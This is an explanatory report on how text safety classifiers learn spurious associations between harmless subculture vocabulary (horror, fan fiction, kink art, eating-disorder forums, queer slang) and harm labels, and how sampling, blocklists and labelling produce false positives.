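# How safety classifiers learn false word associations from internet subcultures

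## What a safety classifier does and when a word association is spurious

A safety classifier is a computer model that scores text for harm, so that an operator can block the text, hide it, send it to a human reviewer or filter it out of a collection. Social media companies run these models on posts and comments. Chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and developers use them to clean training data for new language models. Most safety classifiers learn what counts as harmful from labelled examples. If a word appears mostly in texts labelled harmful, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of harm. It will then flag people who use the word for something else, such as horror fans praising a gory film or members of fetish communities. Researchers have measured these errors in some detail for the names of ethnic and sexual groups, for dialect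 and for reclaimed slurs (insults that the insulted group has taken over for its own use). They have measured them far less for horror or fetish vocabulary, so much of the argument there relies on analogy.

A classifier's errors matter more when fewer people check its decisions. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the digital-rights group EFF, call automated moderation the new norm, and the available counts support this. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms must file a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows about 3.8 billion statements over six months, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. These figures cover images, videos and product listings as well as text, and they depend on what the platforms choose to declare. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci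 (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that TikTok marked 91% of its decisions in the second half of 2025 as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram marked none, although both described extensive automation in their own reports. The 43% is therefore probably too low.

Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. In a March announcement, Meta (2026) said that its newer systems can adapt to slang and even to "niche subcultures". But some Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance and take down legitimate posts, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta replied that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans in its latest tests. That average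 doesn't show whether moderation of a horror forum, for example, has improved or worsened.

### From text to score to decision

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's moderation model, which illustrates how a safety classifier works. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots also use, converts the tokens into a list of numbers that represents the text. Eight small networks, one for each category of undesired content (such as hate, violence and self-harm), then each turn that list into a score between 0 and 1. A high score for violence means, roughly, that the text resembles texts that annotators labelled as violent.

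To turn a score into a decision, the operator chooses a threshold *t*, and the system flags a text *x* whenever its score *s*(*x*) is at least *t*. With *t* = 0.8, the system removes a post that scores 0.81 for violence and leaves up one that scores 0.79. An operator can also set two thresholds, deleting everything that scores above the higher one and sending texts that score between them to a reviewer. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. Moving the threshold does not change the order in which the classifier ranks texts, so if a fan's film review scores higher than a real threat, every threshold low enough to catch the threat also flags the review.

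### Four kinds of system

The simplest safety classifier is a word list, which flags any text containing one of its entries. EFF counts keyword blacklists among the tools platforms used for many years before they turned to AI. A word list scores text only 0 or 1, and it cannot treat two uses of a word differently. Its advantage over later classifiers is that people enter the associations by hand, so anyone with access to the list can find and remove them.

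Trained toxicity scorers replace a word list with a model fitted to labelled examples. The best known is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which scores comments for toxicity, defined roughly as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. OpenAI's model works the same way but scores separate categories. In both, the operator's policy shapes the model only through the labels. What the model has learned about a word is spread across many numerical weights, so nobody can simply look it up.

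A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a chatbot's inputs or outputs are unsafe. It typically takes in the conversation and a list of hazard categories, then generates a short verdict. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as the score. The model can pick up bad associations from the labelled conversations used in its safety training and from the far larger body of text used to train the underlying language model.

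The remaining option is to skip the special training. An operator writes the policy into a prompt and asks a general language model whether a text complies. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, uses general models as judges in a similar way. Three models assess each output, and each gives a yes-or-no verdict on compliance and a risk rating from 0 to 3. On a subset that three people also rated, the models' average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.962. Meta has also begun testing moderation tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). With this approach, an operator should be able to change the policy just by editing a paragraph, provided that the model follows the stated criterion and does not fall back on familiar words.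 Researchers have to test whether it does.

### Counting the errors

A flag is a true positive if the text breaks the policy and a false positive if the text is benign, meaning it does not break the policy. An unflagged text is a true negative if it is benign and a false negative if it breaks the policy. Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 posts, of which 200 break the policy.

| | Breaks the policy | Benign |
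|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 true positives | 196 false positives |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives | 9,604 true negatives |
| All posts | 200 | 9,800 |

The false positive rate is the share of benign texts that the classifier flags, here 196 / 9,800 = 2%. The same 196 errors make up more than half of the 356 flagged posts, so more than half of the people who lose a post have done nothing wrong. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful (160 / 356, or 45%), and recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags (160 / 200, or 80%).

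Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is the least useful of these measures when harm is rare. The invented classifier reaches 97.6%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 98%. Official filings also show that accuracy can be high when recall is low. In the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, Facebook reports an accuracy of 1.00 for its automated moderation and a recall of 0.52. YouTube reports an accuracy of 0.99 on user content and a recall of 0.0015, though this may be a quirk of how the company counts.

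Published error figures therefore have to be read with their denominators in mind. TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, 178 million of them through automated detection, and reinstated 8.8 million after further review, as IT-Online reported. That share, just under 5% of removals, relates to precision rather than the false positive rate, and it omits wrongly removed videos that were never reviewed again. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the content removed by mistake at less than 0.1% of everything produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Since nearly all content is benign, this figure must be close to the false positive rate for removals. But the total runs to hundreds of billions of items, so even a rate well below 0.1% can amount to tens of millions of mistakes. The figure is also an average over all content, so it can't be used to infer the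 rate among posts that mention entrails. In the invented table, all 196 false positives could fall on one horror forum and the overall rate would still be 2%, which is why auditors also compare error rates between groups.

### One word in two sentences

In an invented example, a horror fan writes, "Nobody could gut a victim on screen like he did, and I've seen the film nine times," and someone else writes to a former colleague, "I know where you park, and on Friday I will gut you." Only the message to the colleague violates a rule against threats.

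Suppose a classifier's score depended only on whether a post contained the word "gut". Both posts would get the same score, so at any threshold the classifier would either flag the fan or miss the threat. It would also miss the man who writes "enjoy your last weekend", since that threat contains no gory word.

The word still matters, because replacing "gut" with "thank" would remove the threat. But the message is a threat because it combines the violent verb with a speaker who announces an act, a real person as the target and a day on which it is to happen, none of which the verb supplies by itself. Markov and colleagues similarly argue that neither a negative adjective nor the name of a group is hateful by itself, though the two may be when they appear together.

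A spurious association is a correlation in the training data between the harmful label and a feature that is not what makes a text harmful. Texts containing the feature *w* are labeled harmful more often than texts overall, so P(harmful | *w*) > P(harmful). The feature can be a word, a phrase or even a symbol. OpenAI's testers found that their model gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples came from academic collections of short tweets. A lexical shortcut occurs when a classifier relies on a spuriously associated word or phrase instead of the text's meaning. A classifier does not necessarily rely on every association in its training data, so a lopsided word count is a reason to suspect a shortcut but does not prove one.

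Markov and colleagues report a case that shows both the skew in the training data and the model's error. Of 21 training examples containing the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were hateful and 4 were safe, and the model sometimes classified the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate, though it contains no claim about anyone. Their model also gave high hate and violence scores to texts containing the word "black", when it should distinguish a sentence about hating black people from one about hating black cats. These examples show that a trained classifier can react to a word in this way. Because they involve words for groups of people rather than horror vocabulary, they make the same failure plausible for "gut" but don't measure it.

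If posts containing "gut" are threats more often than other posts are, the word is evidence of a threat to someone who knows nothing else about the post. The association can still be spurious for a classifier, because its input is the whole sentence. Once the sentence makes clear that the victim is a character in a film, the word adds no further evidence. The frequency may also differ between places. A word that often accompanies threats in a sample of abusive messages may rarely do so on a forum about slasher films, and a classifier that relies on the first frequency will repeatedly misjudge posts on the forum.

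### Which words matter depends on the policy

An association is spurious only relative to a policy, so anyone who reports one has to name the policy. The examples so far have assumed a rule against threats. A third invented post, again from a fan, reads, "The entrails come out in one long take and you can see every loop." Under the threat rule this post is benign, and a classifier that flags it because of "entrails" has made a false positive. Under a rule against any gruesome imagery, including descriptions, the same flag is correct, because the post breaks the policy and "entrails" is nearly what the rule is about.

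OpenAI's taxonomy separated threats and support for violence from extremely graphic violence, and it exempted neutral depictions of violence in context. But the model that Markov and colleagues trained on it had one score for all violence and another for extremely graphic violence, with none for threats alone. An operator who wanted to bar threats but allow gore had no score that matched the rule. A high violence score on a very graphic film review could be correct under OpenAI's taxonomy and a mistake under the operator's rule. Markov and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the sentence "I will kill you", which their taxonomy counts as violence but which may be unobjectionable in a novel.

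UniSAFE, a benchmark whose taxonomy Lee and colleagues assembled from company policies and earlier research, has a category named "Disturbing" for shocking, gross or horror content that is not graphic. Gore and threats fall under violence. For images, the "Disturbing" category prohibits content designed to shock, disgust or distress, such as body horror (the genre in which human bodies mutate or come apart) and the grotesque, but permits artistic horror in fictional contexts with warnings. For text, it prohibits shocking, grotesque or "relentlessly bleak" writing for sensational effect, but again allows horror that is clearly fictional and carries a content warning.

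Under such a rule, horror vocabulary is relevant but not decisive. The term "body horror" should affect a classifier's output because the rule for images names it. But the correct label also depends on whether the work is fiction and has a warning, so a classifier that relies on the term alone is using a shortcut, even though the term is in the policy. Some cases remain ambiguous even with that context. A still from a body-horror film, posted with a warning, fits both the prohibition and the permission, so two careful annotators could label it differently without either misreading the rule. If a classifier flags that still, an auditor cannot count the flag as a false positive until somebody has decided which clause takes precedence.

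## Horror, fetish and other communities whose vocabulary appears beside harmful material

Horror fans, fetish communities and people with eating disorders all use words that also appear in threats, abuse or encouragement to self-harm. This overlap can arise in three ways, each of which causes a different kind of classifier error.

In the simplest case, a harmless text and a harmful one share a word, like "gut" in a film review and a threat, and a classifier that ignores the rest of the sentence confuses the two texts.

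Sometimes a single community hosts both harmless and harmful text. Members of one forum may comfort each other in one thread and encourage dangerous dieting in the next. A classifier that learns from the forum's harmful posts can treat any word typical of the forum as a sign of harm, including its name and words from its members' jokes.

People who want to avoid moderation sometimes agree on an innocent word as code for something forbidden. If sellers of a banned drug called it "tomatoes", the word would be good evidence of a sale within their group but no evidence of one on a gardening forum. A classifier that learned the association might then wrongly flag gardeners who had never heard of the code.

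### Violence in fan fiction

Dark fan fiction is a well-documented case of vocabulary shared with harmful material, because its writers label it themselves. Fan fiction is amateur writing based on existing books, films or games, and Archive of Our Own is a large non-profit site that hosts it. The site has four standard warnings, for major character death, rape, underage sex and graphic violence. Writers can apply them, state that none applies, or decline to say. They can also add their own tags, such as "monsters", "blood drinking" or "fluff".

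In *Trigger Warnings* (2022), Wolska, Schröder and colleagues used these labels to train a violence detector. They downloaded 7,866,512 works, of which 571,525 (about 7%) carried the graphic violence warning. The true share of violent works is unknown because authors may decline to use the warnings.

The researchers wanted violent and non-violent examples that were as easy to tell apart as possible. For the violent examples, they chose works that carried the warning and whose other tags often appeared on other violent works, requiring an overlap of 50% for a small collection and 40% for a large one. For the non-violent examples, they chose works whose authors had stated that no warning applied, and favoured those whose tags never appeared on violent works.

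This was a reasonable first approach to a new task, but it probably left out most harmless horror. A gentle vampire story tagged "blood drinking" would rarely qualify as a non-violent example, because violent works also use that tag. But a detector would need such stories to learn that blood and monsters can appear without graphic violence.

Wolska and colleagues compared two kinds of detector. BERT, a transformer, read at most 512 tokens of each work, although the median work had more than 2,000. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, received only a list of the common words and two-word phrases in each work. They scored both with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) and reaches 1 only if the detector makes no mistakes. The scores ran from 0.585 to 0.798, and the support vector machine scored higher than BERT on every version of the data.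 A list of words was enough to predict the warnings that writers gave their works fairly well, at least among works chosen to be easy to separate.

The word-based detector still made many errors. In the large collection with four non-violent works for every violent one, it had a precision of 0.620 and a recall of 0.767. At those rates, it would flag 767 of 1,000 violent works and about 470 of 4,000 non-violent ones, a false positive rate of roughly 12%. This rate is based on the study's labels, and the non-violent works were selected for having little in common with violent fiction. The rate for horror stories without graphic violence might well be higher, but the study did not measure it.

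### A content warning is not a finding of harm

Writers add warnings so that readers can avoid material they would find distressing, and a story can carry a warning without breaking any rule. Wolska and colleagues quote the scene in *Hansel and Gretel* in which the witch burns to death in an oven. Some readers might want a warning for it, but few moderation policies would forbid the tale. A classifier trained on the 571,525 warned works as examples of harmful text would learn to flag a genre.

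Authors also apply labels inconsistently. Qiao and Pope (2022), in *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction*, checked 20 works in each of the site's age-rating categories. They judged that 15 of the 20 works rated for general audiences did not belong in that category, because of profanity or themes such as illness and death. They were not professional raters and the sample was tiny, but the result suggests that a missing label is weak evidence that a text is mild.

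A warning also covers a whole work, which can be as long as a book. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (2024), Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues looked for the passages responsible by searching fan fiction for words linked to eight kinds of warning, including death, violence and racism. They got the words by asking a language model what a story should avoid for sensitive readers, then removed unsuitable entries by hand. They extracted a five-sentence passage around each match, for a total of 4,135. Three annotators read each passage and decided whether it needed the warning.

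For 54% of the passages, none of the three annotators thought a warning was needed, and all three agreed on one for only 9%. Some matches were off topic because a word like "hit" has many uses. Wiegmann and colleagues also single out "undead", "reanimation" and "necromancy" as words that often occur in fantasy scenes and made annotators less certain. The positive rate was 99% for one half of the racism list, which contained many strong slurs, but 31% for one half of the death list, which contained many fantasy concepts.

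Annotators were asked to read as someone with a painful history who wanted to be warned, so even a unanimous vote for a warning did not mean that a passage was harmful in general. All three voted for a warning on a passage about mutilated undead slaves that, as the researchers point out, a horror fan might find enticing. A moderation system that removed the passage would apply the sensitive reader's preference to everyone.

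### Consensual sexual talk and fetish art

The text alone may not be enough to tell whether sexual language is harmful. The same comment on a stranger's body can be harassment under a holiday photograph and welcome under a picture whose owner asked for such comments.

Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, ran into this problem while looking for abusive accounts. They collected 2.2 billion Reddit comments from January 2020 to June 2021, filtered them by language and length, and scored the rest with Perspective. When they checked the results by hand, they found that many high-scoring comments were sexually explicit and came from subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) marked 18+. On one of these, adults share nude pictures of themselves and often invite sexual replies. The researchers decided that the high scores probably did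 not fit the norms of such communities, so they excluded all 18+ subreddits, which removed 79 million comments, or 3.6% of the total.

The episode is direct evidence that a widely used classifier gave high toxicity scores to consensual sexual talk, but it doesn't provide an error rate, because Kumar and colleagues did not count how many of the 79 million comments were benign. They also acknowledge that harassment may occur in adult forums. Leaving the forums out made sense for a study of abusive accounts, but it would make less sense for training data, because the remaining comments would contain sexual words in harassment and seldom in consensual exchanges. Even *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025), a collection of harmless queer slang, excludes adult subreddits from its Reddit examples.

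On Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels, a single label can cover many kinds of post. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10.7 million labels on posts from 2025, of which 7.4 million were "porn" and 2.2 million the milder "sexual". The study grouped posts by the similarity of their text and images and used a language model to describe each group. The "porn" groups included kink and fetish pornography, erotic furry art (pictures of animal characters with human traits) and AI-generated explicit images, many with links to paid sites. The "sexual" groups included queer adult art alongside anime fan art and sensual photographs. However, 53% of the sampled "porn" posts did not fit into any group.

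The "porn" label can be correct for fetish art, since Bluesky defines "porn" as explicit sexual images and explicit furry art meets that definition. When Singh and colleagues checked 111 posts with the label, they agreed that every one was unsafe under Bluesky's policy. An image classifier produces these labels, so the groups are not evidence of how Bluesky treats words. But a developer who trained a text classifier on the captions would pair the everyday vocabulary of kink and furry artists with the same label as commercial pornography. That would be the wrong label for training a classifier to find abuse.

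Bluesky's image system makes mistakes with art and horror. According to a company report that Singh and colleagues cite, its separate label for drawn sexual art was applied mainly when people appealed against automated labels on their pictures. The graphic-media label covers both stills from horror films and photographs of dead and injured people in Gaza and Ukraine. The annotators disagreed with about a fifth of the graphic-media labels they checked. When they reviewed 50 mistaken labels of all kinds, they found film stills among them, a visual parallel to a horror fan's use of the word "gut".

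Disputes about erotica can also arise from a change in the rules rather than a classifier error. In August 2026 Wattpad, an amateur fiction site, banned stories "created primarily for sexual arousal", and many writers began moving their work to Archive of Our Own. In *What Wattpad's New Rules and the Rush to AO3 Truly Reveal*, a post for the advocacy group Center for Online Safety and Liberty, Keisha D (2026) argues that the rule is too vague to apply and that such rules tend to hit queer stories first. The post gives no figures on removals. A removal would be a classifier error only if the new rule permitted the story, for example because its sex scenes serve the plot.

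### Eating disorder communities

Eating disorder discussions combine shared words, a shared community and coded language, and some of the material is dangerous. Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, compared these discussions on Twitter, TikTok and Reddit. They searched Twitter for terms about dieting, body image and eating disorders, and collected 2.6 million posts by 557,000 users between October 2022 and March 2023. They then linked users who had retweeted each other and looked for tightly connected groups.

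In five of the ten largest groups, members often described themselves using the same name for Twitter's eating disorder community. Four of these groups promoted anorexia, while the fifth criticised the promoters as toxic and harmful. A classifier that relied on the shared name would treat the critics the same as the promoters.

Supportive and harmful behaviour were hard to separate even inside the groups that promoted anorexia. Original posts there expressed more sadness, fear and anger than posts in most other groups, while the replies expressed more joy and love. Lerman and colleagues interpret this as people venting and receiving comfort, but they also argue that the comfort helps keep members in a group that normalises their illness. The wording of a kind reply would therefore not be enough to classify it, because the same reply could be benign under a rule about individual posts and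 part of the problem under a rule about communities.

Lerman and colleagues scored posts with Detoxify, an openly available toxicity classifier, which often flagged the critics for swearing at the people they were criticising. The researchers considered these posts to pose little risk, but do not report how often they were flagged. Many of the flags could be correct under a rule against insults, but they would be false positives under a rule against promoting eating disorders. A polite post that presented starvation as wellness would break the second rule but contain no toxic language for the classifier to detect.

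Coded language is also an unreliable sign of harm. Members of communities that promote anorexia use jargon and deliberate misspellings to escape moderation, but on TikTok several misspelled hashtags led to videos about recovery. The researchers suggest that the spellings may have been a way around TikTok's filters. If a platform blocks the whole topic, people trying to get better have the same reason to disguise a word as people promoting the illness.

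Platforms still have reason to moderate such communities. Twitter had the weakest moderation of the three platforms and the most isolated groups promoting anorexia, whereas discussions on TikTok and Reddit were more concerned with recovery. The platforms differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove that moderation made the difference. To moderate them without silencing the critics, a platform would need a classifier that can identify what a post recommends.

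### Direct evidence on horror and kink words

No one appears to have published a false positive rate for a safety classifier on horror or kink vocabulary. A handful of reports cover similar kinds of text, but most don't include numbers.

Wiegmann and colleagues tested 11 models on fan fiction passages and printed examples that every model got wrong. In one, a medical student has to pay his tuition with a cadaver, at a school where his classmates have already emptied the cemeteries. No annotator thought the passage needed a warning for death, but all the models assigned one. A model could make this mistake if it gave more weight to "cadaver", "dead bodies" and "cemeteries" than to the absurd premise. But the example was hand-picked, and the models were predicting warnings for sensitive readers, not violations of a safety policy.

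Anthropic found a similar pattern in a working safety system. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that groups conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, by topic. Anthropic had a language model rate how worrying each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with the flags from its safety classifiers. The ratings and flags generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. However, the classifiers often flagged harmless conversations about the combat statistics of creatures in the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons. An invented example in the paper lists a holy warrior's sword, his damage per hit and his advantage against a "chosen target".

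Violent words are a plausible cause of those flags, but the paper does not test that explanation and gives no rate for the game conversations. It also reports that the classifiers flagged only 60% of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content. Anthropic treated the rest as possible misses. The same classifiers could therefore be too strict with a game and too lenient with fiction that broke the company's rules. Both findings date from 2024 and rely on a model's ratings as the correct answers.

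Other people who write fiction with chatbots have had the same problem. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) reports that OpenAI's content filters spoiled a fantasy role-playing game for some testers, especially in combat scenes. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT's moderation on material from popular television shows. According to *Censoring Creativity*, Penn Engineering's account of their work, the system blocked even some scripts rated PG. The shows were not mainly horror, so the result suggests that the system has difficulty with fictional conflict in general.

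Such errors could affect many people. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classified about half of the requests for fiction in a set of chatbot logs as fan fiction and more than a quarter as sexually explicit, and it treats both figures as underestimates. In one request, a user asked for a scene that recast two video-game characters as violent, sadistic and devoted to each other. A guard model must judge prompts like this, where words that would be alarming in a message about real people describe invented villains.

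Queer slang is the best comparison among subculture vocabularies with measured error rates. Veloso and colleagues collected 3,405 sentences from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles that annotators had judged harmless, and ran two toxicity classifiers on them. A classifier built to filter training data for language models flagged 7.81% of the sentences, while HateBERT flagged 31.16%. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some sentences with phrases that are not slurs, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family", scored just as high. The fourfold gap is a reason not to apply either rate to horror fans or fetish communities, whose error rates could depend just as heavily on which classifier a platform uses.

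## How sampling, filtering and labelling tie words to the harmful label

Two classifiers can treat the same slang differently because they learned from different data. To build a training set, developers collect texts, discard some, have people label the rest and often collect more. Each of these steps can make a harmless word more common among texts labelled harmful than elsewhere.

### Searching where the abuse is

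Abusive posts are rare. In *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019), Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At 0.1%, someone who labelled 10,000 random tweets would find about ten abusive ones. Many researchers therefore use focused sampling, which means collecting posts by keyword, topic or page where they expect abuse.

One popular collection of 16,165 tweets came from a search for words likely to accompany abuse. The search worked, in that 35% of the tweets were abusive, but it also brought in many arguments about whether women should commentate on football. Wiegand and colleagues ranked the collection's words by pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly a word *w* goes with a label:

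PMI(*w*, abusive) = log [ P(abusive | *w*) / P(abusive) ]

A value above zero means that the word is associated with abuse. In one Twitter collection, "commentator" ranked first, "football" third and "announcer" fourth. In another, which was closer to a random sample, the top ten words were all swear words, slurs or insults.

The researchers then trained a classifier on the first collection and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. Even if the classifier caught every abusive tweet, its false positive rate was at least 68%.

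Tests on the original collection had hidden this problem because the topic words helped there. When Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 harmless topic words, F1 fell from 80.5% to 74.7%. In a separate test, deleting only the 17 search terms lowered F1 to 76.3%. The two sets together made up about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

It is less certain how much of the difference between collections comes from sampling. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, objected that the earlier comparison mixed Wikipedia, Twitter and Facebook. They drew both random and topic-based samples from the same collections and found only small differences in the share of abusive posts. In one collection, it was 8.1% in the random samples and 9.3% in the topic-based ones. They concluded that where the text comes from may matter more than how researchers sample it. But the share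 rose to 13.6% when they narrowed the topic to posts mentioning Trump. They also did not test how classifiers reacted to particular words, so their findings do not overturn the football result.

By analogy, a developer who searched for "gut" and "stab" to find threats could collect texts in which those words nearly always appear in a harmful context. Adding film reviews that contain the same words would weaken the association. Wiegand and colleagues recommend this kind of fix for "football", but they did not study violent vocabulary.

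### Group names in toxic comments

A skew can also arise because abusive people favour certain words. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. By Bayes' rule, the word multiplied the chance that a comment was toxic by six:

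P(toxic | "gay") / P(toxic) = P("gay" | toxic) / P("gay") = 3% / 0.5% = 6

In the researchers' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had a similar share, nearly 60% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic, leaving the classifier fewer than 300 benign ones to learn from. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Other group names were less skewed toward toxic comments, or not skewed toward them at all. "Heterosexual", for example, was slightly rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall.

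Dixon and colleagues also tested whether the imbalance caused the errors. To the training data they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, that contained the over-represented terms. For comparison, they trained another classifier with the same number of randomly chosen passages. They tested the classifiers on 77,000 artificial sentences about different groups, using AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random benign one. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 with the chosen passages and fell to 0.946 with the random ones. The differences are small, but they suggest that the missing benign examples were part of the cause.

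### When the source supplies the label

Labelling texts one at a time is expensive, so developers sometimes label a whole website at once. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a large collection of web text that uses a blocklist of about 3.7 million addresses, of the kind schools commonly use to restrict internet access, to identify adult material. The list covers sites devoted to adult content and sites where users can post it, including several social networks. A site-level label is therefore even coarser than a fan fiction warning, which applies to a single work.

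An invented example shows how a site's ordinary words become associated with its label. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 texts, 2,000 of them from a fetish forum, and labels the forum texts harmful and the rest benign without reading them. Members of the forum use "munch" for a casual meet-up in a pub or café. The word appears in 120 texts, 90 of which are invitations from the forum. So 75% of the texts containing "munch" (90 / 120) are labelled harmful, compared with 2% of the whole collection.

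The same arithmetic applies to any other word that is more common on the forum than elsewhere. The blocklist may be accurate enough for a school that wants to keep pupils off the site, but the error comes from reusing its entries to judge individual texts.

HateBERT flagged 31% of the harmless queer slang in Veloso and colleagues' collection. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that HateBERT's developers gave BERT further training on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. This exposed the model to the way those communities write, which is different from labelling every post as harmful. That exposure may explain the errors on queer slang, but this is a guess.

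A single prolific author can have the same effect as a site. In the collection with the football tweets, Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a third had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could do well on this data by recognising three people's favourite subjects and phrases. The researchers suggest limiting the number of posts per author.

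### Word lists

Developers also use word lists to choose the texts a language model learns from. The best-documented case is C4, a collection of web text that Google researchers built to train their T5 language model. They dropped every document containing any word from a blocklist originally made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the dropped documents by topic. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Documents mentioning sexual orientations were especially likely to be dropped. The researchers read 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

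The list also affected dialects unequally. It removed 42% of the documents that a statistical model identified as African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The model inferred these categories from vocabulary, so they are only a rough guide to who wrote the documents.

Removing documents that contain listed words also removes benign uses of those words from a language model's training data, and a developer may later turn that model into a guard model. Removal does not itself label a document harmful for a classifier. A developer who used the list to produce training labels would do more direct damage, because every document containing a listed word would count as harmful.

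In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied the C4 blocklist and a list of hate terms to web sentences that named people. The hate list's second most frequent match was "married to". The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

The closest thing to a horror word list comes from image generation. For *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) asked a chatbot for 30 unsafe terms in each of seven categories, with a benign partner for each term, and used the answers unedited. The "shocking" list includes "macabre" and "nightmarish" alongside "decapitation" and "dismemberment", and the "sexual" list includes "fetish". The chatbot paired "macabre" with the benign term "dark", "nightmarish" with "surreal" and "fetish" with "interest".

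These lists steer a model that generates images from written prompts, rather than training a text moderation classifier. For each pair, the system checks whether the prompt's numerical representation is closer to the unsafe term or to its benign partner. If a category's pairs supply enough evidence that the prompt is unsafe, the system shifts parts of the representation towards the benign side. A request for a macabre puppet theatre could therefore produce a tamer picture than the user wanted, although Park and colleagues did not test prompts of this kind. They found that the system worked about as well with a quarter of the pairs, but they used a nudity detector to measure this, so the result is little evidence about the horror terms.

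The same researchers measured how often a classifier wrongly flags benign words related to a harmful topic. They trained a simple classifier to separate the unsafe terms from everyday words such as "river" and "chair". They tested it on benign terms from combat sports, military history, action films, emergency medicine and butchery, including "stage combat" and "special effects". It wrongly flagged 27% of them, compared with 3.4% of other benign terms. The test used isolated words and short phrases, so it does not measure how often a moderation system would flag a whole post about a film.

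### Labelling without context

Annotators often see a text without knowing who wrote it or for whom. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that hired workers had labelled. In one, the more a tweet's vocabulary suggested African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42). A classifier trained on that collection flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

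Sampling could account for some of this, because the collection's creators had searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech database. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on the labelling. They collected five judgments of each of 1,351 tweets under three sets of instructions. One group of workers saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race directly.

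The workers judged whether each tweet could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, they answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when they saw only the text, 33.1% with the dialect information, and 30.1% with the instruction about race. The tweets were the same, so the choice of texts cannot explain the drop.

The effect depended on the question. When workers said whether a tweet offended them personally, the dialect information made no significant difference, but the instruction about race did. About three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that context changes labels, but not which labels are correct.

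Something similar could happen to a post reading "I'd pay to watch him gut the whole camp again". On a forum about slasher films, the post is obviously about a film. An annotator who sees only the sentence might label it as violence, and the classifier would learn from that label. This example is an analogy, because Sap and colleagues tested the effect of giving annotators information about dialect and race, not about forums.

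### Letting the classifier choose what people label

OpenAI's moderation team had the same difficulty with rare harms. Markov and colleagues report that 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. They used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine which texts people label next. They selected users' texts in three ways: at random, by high scores for some category of harm, and by scores near 0.5, where the classifier's predictions were least certain.

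To measure the benefit, the team started with 6,000 labelled texts and ran three rounds of training. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 texts and the system picked about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. For violence, the shares were 9.9% and 0.5%.

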